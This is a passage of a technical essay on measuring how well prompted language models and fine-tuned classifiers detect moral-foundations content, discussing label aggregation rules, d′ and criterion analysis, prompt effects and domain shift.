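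So whether this text counts as an appeal to loyalty depends on Sonnet 4's answer, which means a miss by Sonnet 4 is unlikely to be counted as one. The two coders who didn't mark the text are each counted as missing a case if Sonnet 4 flags it, and as correct if it doesn't. Real coders' error rates differ, so the exact numbers would vary, but the estimate would still be circular, because a low estimated miss rate gives the model's "no" more weight, which keeps its estimated miss rate low.

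The human annotators also helped to define the labels they were scored on, but each of them labelled only part of a corpus, while the model labelled all of it. The imbalance is worst in the news corpus, which has 73,001 annotations spread over 54,867 passages. At least two thirds of those passages had only one human annotator, so the fit often had one person's label to weigh against the model's and no third label to settle a disagreement.

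Kozminski University's article describes a comparison with a "probabilistic human benchmark" but omits that the models themselves contributed to that benchmark. It also mentions that Skórski and Landowska are developing Moralytics, a platform for auditing the moral sensitivity of AI systems. A cleaner test would fit the labels to the human votes alone and then score the model. For now, the 19.4% is probably too low and the human 52.7% may well be too high, but we don't know by how much.

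*Beyond Human Judgment* reports that the models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators, a figure that also needs care. The Reddit corpus had only six coders, so with the model included there are seven places, and the possible percentiles are 14, 29, 43 and so on. Sonnet 4's score of 100 for sanctity means that it ranked above six people. On the simpler question of whether a comment had any moral content, Sonnet 4 ranked in the middle, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick each ranked below all six coders. The averages cover only these three models. They leave out GPT-5 mini, which ranked near the middle of the human annotators for authority, loyalty and sanctity on the news corpus.

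Skórski and Landowska had an independent expert review posts where a model had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. This is some evidence that people overlook moral content. But the review covered only posts where the models had flagged more, so it could not have revealed anything the models missed.

The printed examples also leave a lot of room for argument. In one, a commenter tells someone whose cat is missing to report the theft to the police. No coder marked the comment as moral, but Sonnet 4 marked it for care, fairness and authority, the last because the commenter appeals to the police. Care seems right, and the coders plausibly overlooked it. But whether telling someone to call the police expresses respect for authority depends on how broadly the concept is defined, and an attentive coder could reasonably have said no.

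### What majority labels did for GPT-4

Bulla and colleagues scored each of the six coders of the comments on everyday life against the majority vote of the other coders, and scored the models against the same labels. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.66, weighted by how often each foundation occurred, and the human coders had 0.59. Compared with the best coder for each foundation, GPT-4 scored slightly lower (0.69 versus 0.71).

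Their explanation for the first result is sensible. The reference label is a kind of average of human judgements, so a model that beats the typical coder may be closer to the average opinion than any one person is. That is useful for content analysis, but much more modest than seeing moral truths that people overlook. The same explanation could account for a good part of the result in *Beyond Human Judgment*.

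Skórski and Landowska's main criticism of this study, that it excluded ambiguous comments, is a strong one. Bulla and colleagues removed comments that one coder had called non-moral and another had assigned a moral foundation. They also removed comments whose coders were unsure, and the whole French politics section because agreement there was low. This filter, which a tool in actual use doesn't have, left 5,594 of 17,886 comments. In the invented case above, the annotators disagreed on 50 of the 100 texts, and a similar filter would have removed many of them.

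GPT-4's errors moved in the direction that the invented case predicts, even on this easier material. It caught 69% of the loyalty comments, but only 26% to 30% of its loyalty flags were correct, depending on the prompt. General models seemed to miss too much when judged by the inclusive rule, while GPT-4 seemed to flag too much when judged by the majority rule. It therefore makes little sense to call general models "conservative" or "over-sensitive" about morality without saying which labels they were compared with.

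### A classifier learns the rule it is scored by

These results don't show that a prompted model is the better tool, because neither *Beyond Human Judgment* nor Bulla and colleagues included a classifier fine-tuned on moral labels. A prompted model can outperform the average annotator and still do worse than a fine-tuned classifier such as DeBERTa.

DeBERTa, though, was trained on comments with the same kind of inclusive labels as its test comments. Thousands of them counted as positive because one coder out of three or four had marked them, so DeBERTa could learn that a faint hint is enough. Sonnet 4 had no way to know this from an instruction to mark the moral values that a text expresses. DeBERTa's training is a real advantage if the user wants inclusive labels, but if the user wants something closer to the majority's reading, part of DeBERTa's lead in *The Moral Gap* comes from having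 learnt the wrong rule.

The rule may not explain the whole lead. Trager and colleagues trained and tested BERT on majority labels, and it still beat the small general models they prompted. Nobody seems to have tested a strong general model and a fine-tuned classifier on these comments under both rules, which would show how much the rule contributes.

The closest thing to such evidence comes from another subject. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them for sexism. Prompting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and fine-tuning encoders on the labels gave fairly close overall scores but opposite kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, which the annotators had mostly not labelled sexist,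 while the encoders missed sexism that was implicit or presented as advice. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism, it over-flagged less but didn't stop, so the missing definition was evidently only part of the problem.

### Keep the disagreement or settle it?

Some researchers avoid choosing between the inclusive and the majority rule by recording the share of annotators who marked a text. If one in three marks it, they record "one third" as the label and score a tool on how close it comes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, included this as one of its two tasks. The other was to predict each named annotator's label.

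The main argument for keeping the distribution of annotators' labels is that a single label loses information. After a majority vote, a text that two of three annotators marked looks the same as one that all three marked, and a tool that gives the dissenter's label is counted as wrong. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that tools make more mistakes on contested texts, so an average score partly reflects how many such texts a corpus contains.

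The choice of scoring method can also change which team wins. In a 2023 competition on sexism in tweets that Bazaid and Zubiaga describe, the team that ranked first on yes-or-no answers ranked 14th to 16th when the organisers scored predicted distributions.

If reasonable people have different moral outlooks, a spread of labels may be the most accurate description of a text's moral language, and a majority vote would turn one group's outlook into the standard. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority label, but as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". In the study, people and models judged 500 short moral scenarios and gave their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time, but often for different reasons. On everyday wrongs, the overlap in the principles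 chosen was 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two of these models, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. Because the models resembled one another much more than the people did, replacing a panel of human annotators with a panel of models would give much less variety than the panel's size suggests.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the full distributions of human and model judgements on 1,618 real dilemmas. Models reproduced the human distribution when people largely agreed, but the match worsened sharply as disagreement grew. Both studies asked whether an act was wrong. Identifying what a text appeals to is a different task, but annotators have to rely on much the same intuitions to do it.

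Tools are not yet good at predicting disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that language models' judgements show less disagreement than people's do. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), telling a reasoning model to consider annotators' different possible perspectives improved its predictions only slightly. Training on the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of on the majority label, helps somewhat more. It brought Bazaid and Zubiaga's encoders closer to the annotators on contested comments, but it made them worse on unanimous ones, and they still couldn't reliably tell which comments people would disagree about.

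The distributions also rest on very few votes. If one of three annotators marks a text, the share of similar people who would mark it could plausibly be anything from about 1% to 90%. Three votes can show that people disagree about a text, but they are far too few to measure how much. Much of this noise cancels out when a researcher averages over thousands of texts, but not when someone is deciding about a single post.

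A platform must eventually either remove a post or leave it up, and a helpline must either call someone or not. Testing a tool's decisions also requires yes-or-no answers to compare them with. But a platform can keep the annotators' votes until it has to decide, then apply a cut-off, such as acting if at least a third, or at least half, of them would call the post a threat. The inclusive and majority rules are two cut-offs on the same votes, the first set at a single vote and the second at half.

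A refinement called jury learning, which Bazaid and Zubiaga also describe, models each annotator separately so that the user can choose whose judgement counts. A platform could choose a jury with more members from the group that a post attacks. People may dispute that choice, but they can at least see it. A platform that takes the majority vote of whoever happened to do the labelling is also choosing whose judgement counts, but nobody has to defend that choice.

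## Can better prompts close the gap?

Users whose tool misses too much will usually try a better prompt first. Skórski and Landowska tested an engineered prompt that urged the models to look for moral content and reminded them that a text can have several labels. The gains were "inconsistent and minimal", and some models got worse. They concluded that there is a limit to how much prompting can help.

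A prompt can help a model find more true cases in two ways. An instruction such as "flag the comment if there is any hint of loyalty" works much like lowering a classifier's threshold. A rule such as "count devotion to a sports team as loyalty" can help the model distinguish loyalty comments from others, which it must do better to match DeBERTa.

### Separating sensitivity from willingness to flag

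Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, has a measure for this. It treats a judge, human or software, as giving every text a score and flagging the texts that score above a threshold. The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the scores of positive and negative texts in units of their spread, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines it:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

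The true positive rate is the same as recall. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula assumes that the scores of positive and negative texts follow bell curves of equal width. A d′ of 0 is equivalent to guessing. At a d′ of 1, a random positive text outscores a random negative one 76% of the time, and at a d′ of 2, 92% of the time.

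DeBERTa's two thresholds on Reddit loyalty show why this is useful. At one, it missed 20.2% of the loyalty comments and wrongly flagged 19.4% of the others, which gives a d′ of 1.70. At the other, it missed 36.1% and wrongly flagged about 9%, which also gives 1.70. The error rates are very different, but the classifier ranks the comments the same way at both thresholds.

The theory's criterion c measures willingness to flag and equals minus half the sum of the two z values. It is 0 when the miss rate equals the false alarm rate, positive when the judge flags sparingly, and negative when the judge flags freely.

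### What the engineered prompt changed

For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the engineered prompt looks like a great success if we consider only the misses. On Reddit loyalty, its miss rate fell from 58.4% to 25.6%. But its false alarm rate rose from 9.1% to 34.8%:

- Simple prompt: d′ = z(0.416) − z(0.091) = −0.21 + 1.33 = 1.12
- Engineered prompt: d′ = z(0.744) − z(0.348) = 0.66 + 0.39 = 1.05

The new prompt moved the criterion from 0.77 to −0.13 but hardly changed d′. Per 1,000 comments, Sonnet 3.7 found 36 more appeals to loyalty with the new prompt but raised about 230 more false alarms, and its F1 dropped from 0.381 to 0.318. At the threshold used for its published error rates, DeBERTa missed fewer appeals and raised far fewer false alarms than Sonnet 3.7 did with the new prompt.

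The engineered prompt affected GPT-4o-mini quite differently. On Twitter fairness, it cut the model's miss rate from 73.4% to 51.8%, while the false alarm rate rose only from 12.8% to 14.0%. The model got better at telling the tweets apart, with d′ roughly doubling from 0.51 to 1.04, and F1 rose from 0.355 to 0.556.

That is a gain of 0.201, although Skórski and Landowska write that prompt engineering raised F1 by "up to +0.078". That figure matches Claude Sonnet 4's gain on Twitter sanctity, which was the largest for that model but far from the largest in their tables. They therefore understate how much prompting helped the weaker models.

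We can calculate d′ the same way for each foundation and average the results. The table leaves out Haiku 3.5 and o4-mini under the engineered prompt on Reddit, because their rows in the paper are identical and may belong to either model.

| Average d′ over the five foundations | Twitter, simple prompt | Twitter, engineered prompt | Reddit, simple prompt | Reddit, engineered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
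| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

DeBERTa's averages are 1.79 on Twitter and 1.65 on Reddit. The two Sonnet models began at about 1 and stayed there. On Twitter, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini started well below them and rose only to about the same level with the better prompt. So there seems to be a plateau, which only the stronger models had reached without the better prompt.

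F1 scores don't show this pattern. On Twitter loyalty, Sonnet 3.7's F1 rose from 0.398 to 0.513 while its d′ fell from 0.91 to 0.77. Nearly a third of the tweets count as appeals to loyalty, so flagging more of them can raise F1 even if the extra flags are less accurate. On Twitter authority, GPT-4o-mini's d′ rose from 0.58 to 0.86, but its F1 fell from 0.436 to 0.343 because the model had become much stricter. Its false alarms dropped from 20.1% to 5.5%, and its misses increased.

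Small differences in d′ don't mean much, because the assumption of equal spread may not hold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions and found that one spread was 52% to 84% as wide as the other. If the positive texts have the wider spread, lowering the threshold reduces the calculated d′ even when the ranking stays the same. This could explain the slight falls for the Sonnet models, and could even hide a small improvement. GPT-4o-mini's gain on fairness is more reliable, because its false alarm rate barely changed.

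### Removing the instruction to look harder

Skórski and Landowska also removed the instructions meant to raise recall, and the models then found fewer moral foundations. The researchers infer that language models "inherently under-detect moral content".

This doesn't follow, because there is no reason to expect a model to set its threshold so low when it hasn't been given the inclusive rule. A human coder would probably also flag less if nobody said that faint hints count. The experiment shows that such instructions move the threshold, but we would need the false alarm rates from the same runs to tell whether they do anything else.

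More recent models also seem to respond to prompts mainly by changing how readily they act. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's message). They counted refusing an unsafe request as a correct detection and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Of the variation that other factors left unexplained, the kind of prompt explained 29% for the criterion, which measures how readily a model refuses, but only 8% for d′, which measures how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering.

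Refusing a request is a different task from labelling a text, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models. But d′ differed much more between models than between prompts, which suggests that someone who needs better detection should try another model before rewording the prompt again.

### Asking for all five labels at once

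Chen and colleagues found that it did help to name all five moral foundations in one prompt and ask for a 1 or a 0 for each in a single reply. Earlier studies had often asked about one foundation per request ("Does the following text express the moral foundation of authority?"). On Reddit data, Chen and colleagues report that the change raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Another table in their paper lists the one-by-one scores as 0.17 and 0.26, so the gain on sanctity may be about half as large.

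The all-at-once prompt also had significantly higher AUCs across the three corpora, so it improved the ranking of the texts as well as the rate of flagging.

To find out why, they again asked about one foundation at a time, but included the model's all-at-once answers for the other four in the prompt. This recovered most or all of the gain. They conclude that the model uses the way labels occur together, since a text about sanctity is somewhat more likely to be about loyalty too. However, the correlations in the corpora are weak (0.24 or less, where 1 is a perfect match). The full list may help just as much by showing the model what to distinguish sanctity from.

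The researchers then added definitions of the foundations, labelled examples and lists of moral words to the prompt, with no significant gain. Asking for a reason before each label significantly lowered the AUC. They suggest that spotting moral content may not need analytical reasoning. The way they measured performance may also partly explain the drop. Once a model has written that a text "doesn't mention anything related to Loyalty/Betrayal", it is almost certain to write 0 next, so doubtful texts and clear ones get nearly the same score.

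The definitions and examples were a fairly weak test of what context can do. The definitions came from a benchmark of language models' own morality, so they didn't contain the annotators' rules, and there were at most five examples. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) describes a study of political debates in which accuracy kept improving up to about 25 to 50 examples.

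### Reading a threshold from the model's probabilities

If most prompts mainly move the threshold, it would be better to move it directly. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text, and gives every possible next piece a probability before choosing one. Some providers let users see these probabilities. Chen and colleagues use them as follows:

1. The model answers 1 or 0 for a foundation.
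2. The software looks for the opposite digit among the 20 most probable pieces at that point in the reply.
3. It rescales the probabilities of the two digits so that they add up to 1, and takes the share for "1" as the score.
4. If the opposite digit isn't in the top 20, the score is simply 1 or 0.

In their example, the model answers 1 for sanctity. The probabilities are 0.697 for "1" and 0.301 for "0", so the score is 0.697 ÷ (0.697 + 0.301), or about 0.70. A user who wants fewer false alarms can require a score of at least 0.9, and one who wants fewer misses can accept 0.2. The user can choose the threshold by checking error rates on some labelled texts, without changing the prompt.

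A rough idea of prevalence can also be enough to set a threshold. In a collection of writings about 60 societies, most of the moral categories appeared in fewer than 5% of the texts. Chen and colleagues therefore flagged only the top 5% of scores for each category.

When the provider hides the probabilities, a user can ask the model how confident it is. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether four commercial models could tell if a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. No model identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages under any of the five prompts. Yet the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. Applying a threshold to those ratings would have classified the messages fairly well, even though the model's yes-or-no answers were almost useless.

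Adjusting the threshold can't improve the ranking. With the all-at-once prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average AUC on Twitter was 0.77, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05 if the two spreads are equal. With Skórski and Landowska's engineered prompt, the same model had a d′ of 0.98, so the two teams got almost the same result with different prompts.

### Do the labels change with the wording?

Rewording a prompt can also change the labels, even when the meaning stays the same. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had two models sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person or a location. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. The best prompt for GPT-4o-mini began "Examine the meaning of the question", and the worst began "If someone asks the following question".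 Few researchers would expect that choice to matter, and most would have reported results from whichever version they wrote.

Labels were more stable when the models rated the truth of political claims. A majority vote over several prompts also removed much of the variation, but ten prompts cost ten times as much to run as one.

Chen and colleagues report far more stable results for moral foundations. Rewording their prompt changed the AUC by 0.01 at most, and reordering the foundations made little difference. But they tried only one rewording, and AUC would not change if the rewording only shifted the model's threshold.

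Prompt wording affects the labels for some texts more than others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran 64 versions of a prompt through seven small open models, using texts from 14 political science studies, including one on moral rhetoric. For six of the models, labels changed more between prompts on texts that three human coders had disagreed about. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model, whose labels were erratic on both easy and hard texts.

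Users can easily check which labels depend on a prompt's wording by running a few reworded versions on the same texts. Texts whose labels change are good candidates for human review. This check won't catch texts that a model mislabels the same way every time.

### Giving the model the annotators' rules

Nakamura and colleagues also compared the effects of different parts of a prompt. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with the human coders the most, by about 3 percentage points. Assigning the model a role raised it by about 1 point, and definitions and step-by-step reasoning each raised it by less than 1. These gains are small, but the study used short rules and weak models.

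A fuller set of rules had a much larger effect in one of the studies, where coders separated political from military content in foreign policy discussions. The researchers rewrote the coding guide to specify what to include, what to exclude and how to handle mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a test that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, several recent models' agreement with the coders was between 0.54 and 0.64. Two models with 7 billion parameters did worse with the longer guide.

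That result is encouraging for new projects, but it doesn't carry over directly to the moral foundations corpora. The coders relabelled the texts under the new guide, so the labels became clearer along with the prompt. With an existing corpus, a prompt can only give the model the rules its annotators followed.

Such rules can be impossible to guess. When Gunes and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of bills in the US Congress by topic, the models often put bills about abortion under health, but the coding scheme puts them under civil rights. A prompt can include that rule in one sentence. Across their tests, a little added context brought most of the improvement, and adding more sometimes lowered accuracy.

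Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to give a strong model the full Reddit manual and score it on the Reddit comments. The closest result is Bazaid and Zubiaga's on sexism, where GPT-5.6 Terra over-flagged less when given the annotators' definition but still over-flagged.

### Letting software search for the prompt

Both teams wrote their moral foundations prompts by hand, but a program can try far more versions than a person can. In DSPy, a framework that Gunes and colleagues describe, the user supplies labelled texts and a measure of success, such as F1. An optimiser then generates different instructions and sets of examples, scores each version on the labelled texts, and keeps the best. HALC, another system, tested more than 1,500 prompts in over two million requests to a locally run model.

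There seem to be no published tests of these optimisers on moral foundations, so they could still break the plateau. But they need labelled texts, which removes much of the appeal of prompting, and someone with several thousand labelled posts can train a classifier instead. Automatic search makes more sense for a user with a few hundred labelled posts, which is enough to compare prompts but perhaps too few to train a classifier.

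The choice of metric also matters. If the optimiser maximises F1, it may just find a wording that improves the threshold, which a user with access to the probabilities could easily adjust directly. Maximising AUC would favour prompts that rank the texts better. With either metric, the final score has to come from texts that the search never used, because the best of 1,500 prompts will have come out ahead partly by luck.

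### A ceiling for which models?

The plateau at a d′ of about 1 appeared in tests of five models from 2024 and 2025 with a handful of prompts. It is good evidence that telling those models to look harder would not have made them as good as DeBERTa. It is weak evidence about prompts that contain the annotators' rules or dozens of examples, and about the models of late 2026.

A language model can do better on this task with fine-tuning. On Reddit, Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.74 with the all-at-once prompt, compared with 0.91 for CHARM, a fine-tuned Llama model of the same size.

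The level at which performance plateaus also depends on the labels. In *The Moral Gap*, Sonnet 4's d′ for Reddit loyalty was 1.19 with the simple prompt. The error rates in *Beyond Human Judgment* imply a d′ of about 2.2. That is probably too high, but it is still far above anything the engineered prompt achieved for either Sonnet model. So for a strong model, learning which rule the labels follow may help more than rewording the prompt again.

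## Does a specialised classifier keep its lead on new kinds of text?

Users who can't train their own classifier may be applying an existing one to texts quite unlike those it was trained on, a difference called domain shift. Domain shift can also make prompted general models less accurate, but they aren't fitted to a single corpus of moral labels, so it should affect them less.

### Three kinds of domain shift

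The texts can also differ in date, length and vocabulary. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the tweets in the Twitter corpus date from 2010 to 2017 and average 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the Reddit comments date from 2020 and 2021 and average 42. The tweets are full of activist hashtags, and many of the comments use forum abbreviations such as "NTA", for "not the asshole". A classifier that has learned to connect #BlackLivesMatter with fairness can't use that connection on a comment about two sisters arguing over who should pay for a wedding, even though their argument is about fairness.

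Prevalence can also differ between corpora, with appeals to loyalty almost three times as common in the tweets as in the Reddit comments. Differences within one corpus can be even larger. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) lists sanctity in 9.0% of the tweets about the Baltimore protests and 52.8% of those about #MeToo.

Suppose a classifier had the same error rates on both topics, missing 26.2% of the tweets labelled as sanctity and wrongly flagging 13.8% of the rest, as DeBERTa did on Twitter. It would flag about 455 of every 1,000 #MeToo tweets and 192 of every 1,000 Baltimore tweets. About 86% of the #MeToo flags would be correct, but only 35% of the Baltimore ones. A researcher who counted flags would conclude that sanctity was a bit more than twice as common in the #MeToo tweets, when according to the labels it was almost six times as common.

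Finally, the same word can mean different things in different kinds of text. "Clean" is on the sanctity lists of all three moral dictionaries, and it may well be a moral word in a post about heroin, but it probably isn't in a post about a kitchen. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023) point out in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* that annotators' instructions also vary, as they did between the news and Twitter corpora, so annotators can label the same words by different rules.

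Nguyen and colleagues found puzzling labels in two collections of short moral rules. In one, "People should temper honesty with compassion, especially when it comes to family" is not labelled as care. In the other, "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" is not labelled as fairness. They suspect that these labels are noise. Whatever the cause, a classifier trained on the Reddit annotators' labels will be marked wrong when it labels such rules sensibly.

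Adjusting a classifier's threshold can deal with a change in prevalence, and training it on more varied texts can help with unfamiliar language. If the labels follow different rules, the classifier needs new labelled examples, whereas the user of a prompted model can try writing the new rules into the prompt.

### DeBERTa on the other corpus

Skórski and Landowska also tested DeBERTa on each corpus after training it on the other. Its average AUC over the five foundations fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on Twitter and from 0.87 to 0.78 on Reddit. For authority in tweets, it fell from 0.899 to 0.749. They report these results in table rows marked "BERT-OOD" (for "out of domain") but don't mention them in their discussion.

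The table compares F1 scores. The "best general model" is whichever of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher with the simple prompt.

| F1 | Reddit: DeBERTa trained on Reddit | Reddit: DeBERTa trained on Twitter | Reddit: best general model | Twitter: DeBERTa trained on Twitter | Twitter: DeBERTa trained on Reddit | Twitter: best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.706 | 0.615 | 0.616 | 0.787 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
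| Fairness | 0.643 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.780 | 0.630 | 0.685 |
| Loyalty | 0.542 | 0.392 | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.536 | 0.427 |
| Authority | 0.590 | 0.495 | 0.460 | 0.742 | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Sanctity | 0.439 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.671 | 0.509 | 0.420 |

When DeBERTa was trained on one corpus and tested on the other, it no longer beat the general models in every comparison. It lost to Sonnet 4 on Reddit loyalty and to Sonnet 3.7 on Twitter fairness, and it practically tied with Sonnet 3.7 on Reddit care. It led in the other seven comparisons, some by a wide margin.

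Much of that remaining lead probably comes from the threshold. On Reddit loyalty, the borrowed DeBERTa's d′ (how well it tells texts apart) is 1.06, slightly below Sonnet 3.7 (1.12) and Sonnet 4 (1.19). Averaged over the five foundations, its d′ is 1.14 on Reddit and 1.06 on Twitter, compared with 1.08 and 1.06 for Sonnet 3.7. DeBERTa averaged 1.65 and 1.79 when it was trained on the same corpus it was tested on. So nearly all of its advantage in telling texts apart came from training on posts like those in the test.

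The F1 scores under the engineered prompt support the same conclusion. Sonnet 3.7 came within 0.03 of the borrowed DeBERTa for authority, loyalty and sanctity on the Twitter data, just by flagging more readily.

A borrowed classifier may well do worse than the table suggests, because someone without labelled posts can't check where the threshold should be. A loyalty threshold that works on tweets is likely to flag too many Reddit comments.

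The shift between these two corpora is also fairly mild. Both consist of English social media posts, many of them about politics, and were annotated in much the same way. A sermon or a helpline message differs much more from a tweet than a Reddit comment does, so I expect a larger drop on those texts.

### Prompting on five new kinds of text

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of texts. They compared GPT-4o-mini, prompted for all five foundations at once, with Mformer, which several of the same researchers had built two years earlier. Four of their new datasets had labels that Mformer could predict:

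- 29,239 short rules of thumb about social life
- 11,375 rules of thumb based on chatbots' replies
- 320 arguments from online debates
- 132 vignettes by psychologists, each describing a violation of one foundation

The prompted model had a higher AUC than Mformer for every foundation on the vignettes and on both sets of rules. On the debate arguments the two scored about the same, with Mformer slightly ahead on loyalty (0.85 against 0.83) and sanctity (0.83 against 0.82). Chen and colleagues report that the overall difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, their test treats the 20 pairs of scores as independent, but the scores come from only four sets of texts.

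The fifth dataset has 2,700 longer texts about social norms, and the task is to say whether a text supports a value, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. The alternatives to prompting were two systems built on fine-tuned language models. Prompting was the most accurate method on the part of the dataset that was new to those two systems, but it was right only 60% of the time.

Prompting did best on the vignettes, with an average AUC of 0.96. These are unusually clear cases, because the psychologists wrote each one to violate a particular foundation. They have also been public since 2015, so they may have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data, possibly with the answers. Mformer did well on most of the vignettes but sometimes labelled loyalty violations as authority violations, for example when a head cheerleader booed her own school's team.

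A prompted model can also apply a label that a specialised classifier wasn't trained on. Some psychologists have proposed liberty as a sixth foundation, which Mformer can't score without new training. GPT-4o-mini made only one mistake in picking out the liberty vignettes. On the chatbot rules, it detected liberty about as well as two encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned on that dataset.

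### Does some training help a general model?

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 texts from the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora, then tested each version on the vignettes, the arguments and the two sets of rules.

Training on 50 or 300 texts often made the model worse, especially on loyalty and sanctity. A sample of 50 contains only about ten texts labelled as sanctity, so the model may have learned the peculiarities of those ten. With 3,000 texts, it improved on care, fairness and authority but got worse on loyalty and sanctity. With 30,000, it beat Mformer in 17 of the 20 comparisons (five foundations on four datasets). The version without fine-tuning was still the best of the tools in 12 of the 20.

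The differences were small, with average AUCs 0.02 to 0.04 lower after fine-tuning on 30,000 texts. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on a few hundred of other people's labelled tweets and comments can reduce performance. All the training texts came from the old corpora, so a few hundred labelled texts from the user's own source might still help.

### Classifiers built for new text

Researchers have tried to make classifiers cope better with unfamiliar text. Guo and colleagues attached a second network to BERT that tries to tell which dataset a text came from, and trained BERT to make this as hard as possible. The aim is for BERT to recognise authority without relying on the hallmarks of tweets or news articles. The training also uses unlabelled texts from the new domain, which any user has. To deal with uneven prevalence, it gives positive examples of a rare label more weight:

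weight of a label = number of negative examples ÷ number of positive examples

This method outperformed earlier ones on many unfamiliar datasets. It can do little when annotators followed different rules, because adjusting the texts doesn't reveal what those rules were.

Fu and Rizoiu's CHARM, from September 2026, starts with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on 30% of the training texts from the three usual corpora and on a fourth dataset, MFTCXplain. This has 3,245 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, with labels for hate speech and highlights on the words that justify each moral label. CHARM's training and design have five main parts:

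1. A first round of training adapts Llama to predict the five foundations. It leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, equal to 0.56% of the model.
2. A second round, on MFTCXplain only, teaches a component to find the words that annotators would highlight. CHARM then gives those words more weight when it combines the words of a text into one representation.
3. A word list scores the text on seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family, returning favours and respecting property. These come from another theory of morality, morality as cooperation, and CHARM adds them to its representation of the text.
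4. CHARM estimates the probability that the text is hate speech and adjusts the representation accordingly.
5. A final layer produces ten scores, one for the virtue and one for the vice of each foundation.

The weight of each word in the second part is a mixture:

weight = (1 − α) × Llama's own weight + α × weight from the predicted highlights

CHARM learns α, which lies between 0 and 1, during training. The whole process took about an hour on two graphics processors.

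The table gives average AUCs. Mformer was trained on the first three datasets and CHARM on the first four. The prompted model is GPT-4o-mini with Chen and colleagues' prompt.

| AUC | CHARM | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Reddit | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| News | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| MFTCXplain | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
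| Rules about social life | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Rules from chatbot replies | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Moral vignettes | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

CHARM beat Mformer on all five datasets that neither had trained on. Compared with the prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, it did better on the Brazilian comments, worse on the vignettes and the chatbot rules, and the same or nearly the same on the other two. By F1 score, GPT-4o-mini was also ahead on the rules about social life (0.52 against 0.46). Fu and Rizoiu suggest that training on opinionated posts and news articles does not prepare a classifier well for abstract statements about how people should behave.

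It is less clear which parts of CHARM account for its performance. Fu and Rizoiu single out the cooperation scores, and F1 on the debate arguments fell from 0.54 to 0.43 without them. They also write that removing these scores hurt AUC most on the two sets of rules, but in their table AUC rose, from 0.77 to 0.79 on the rules about social life and from 0.73 to 0.75 on the chatbot rules.

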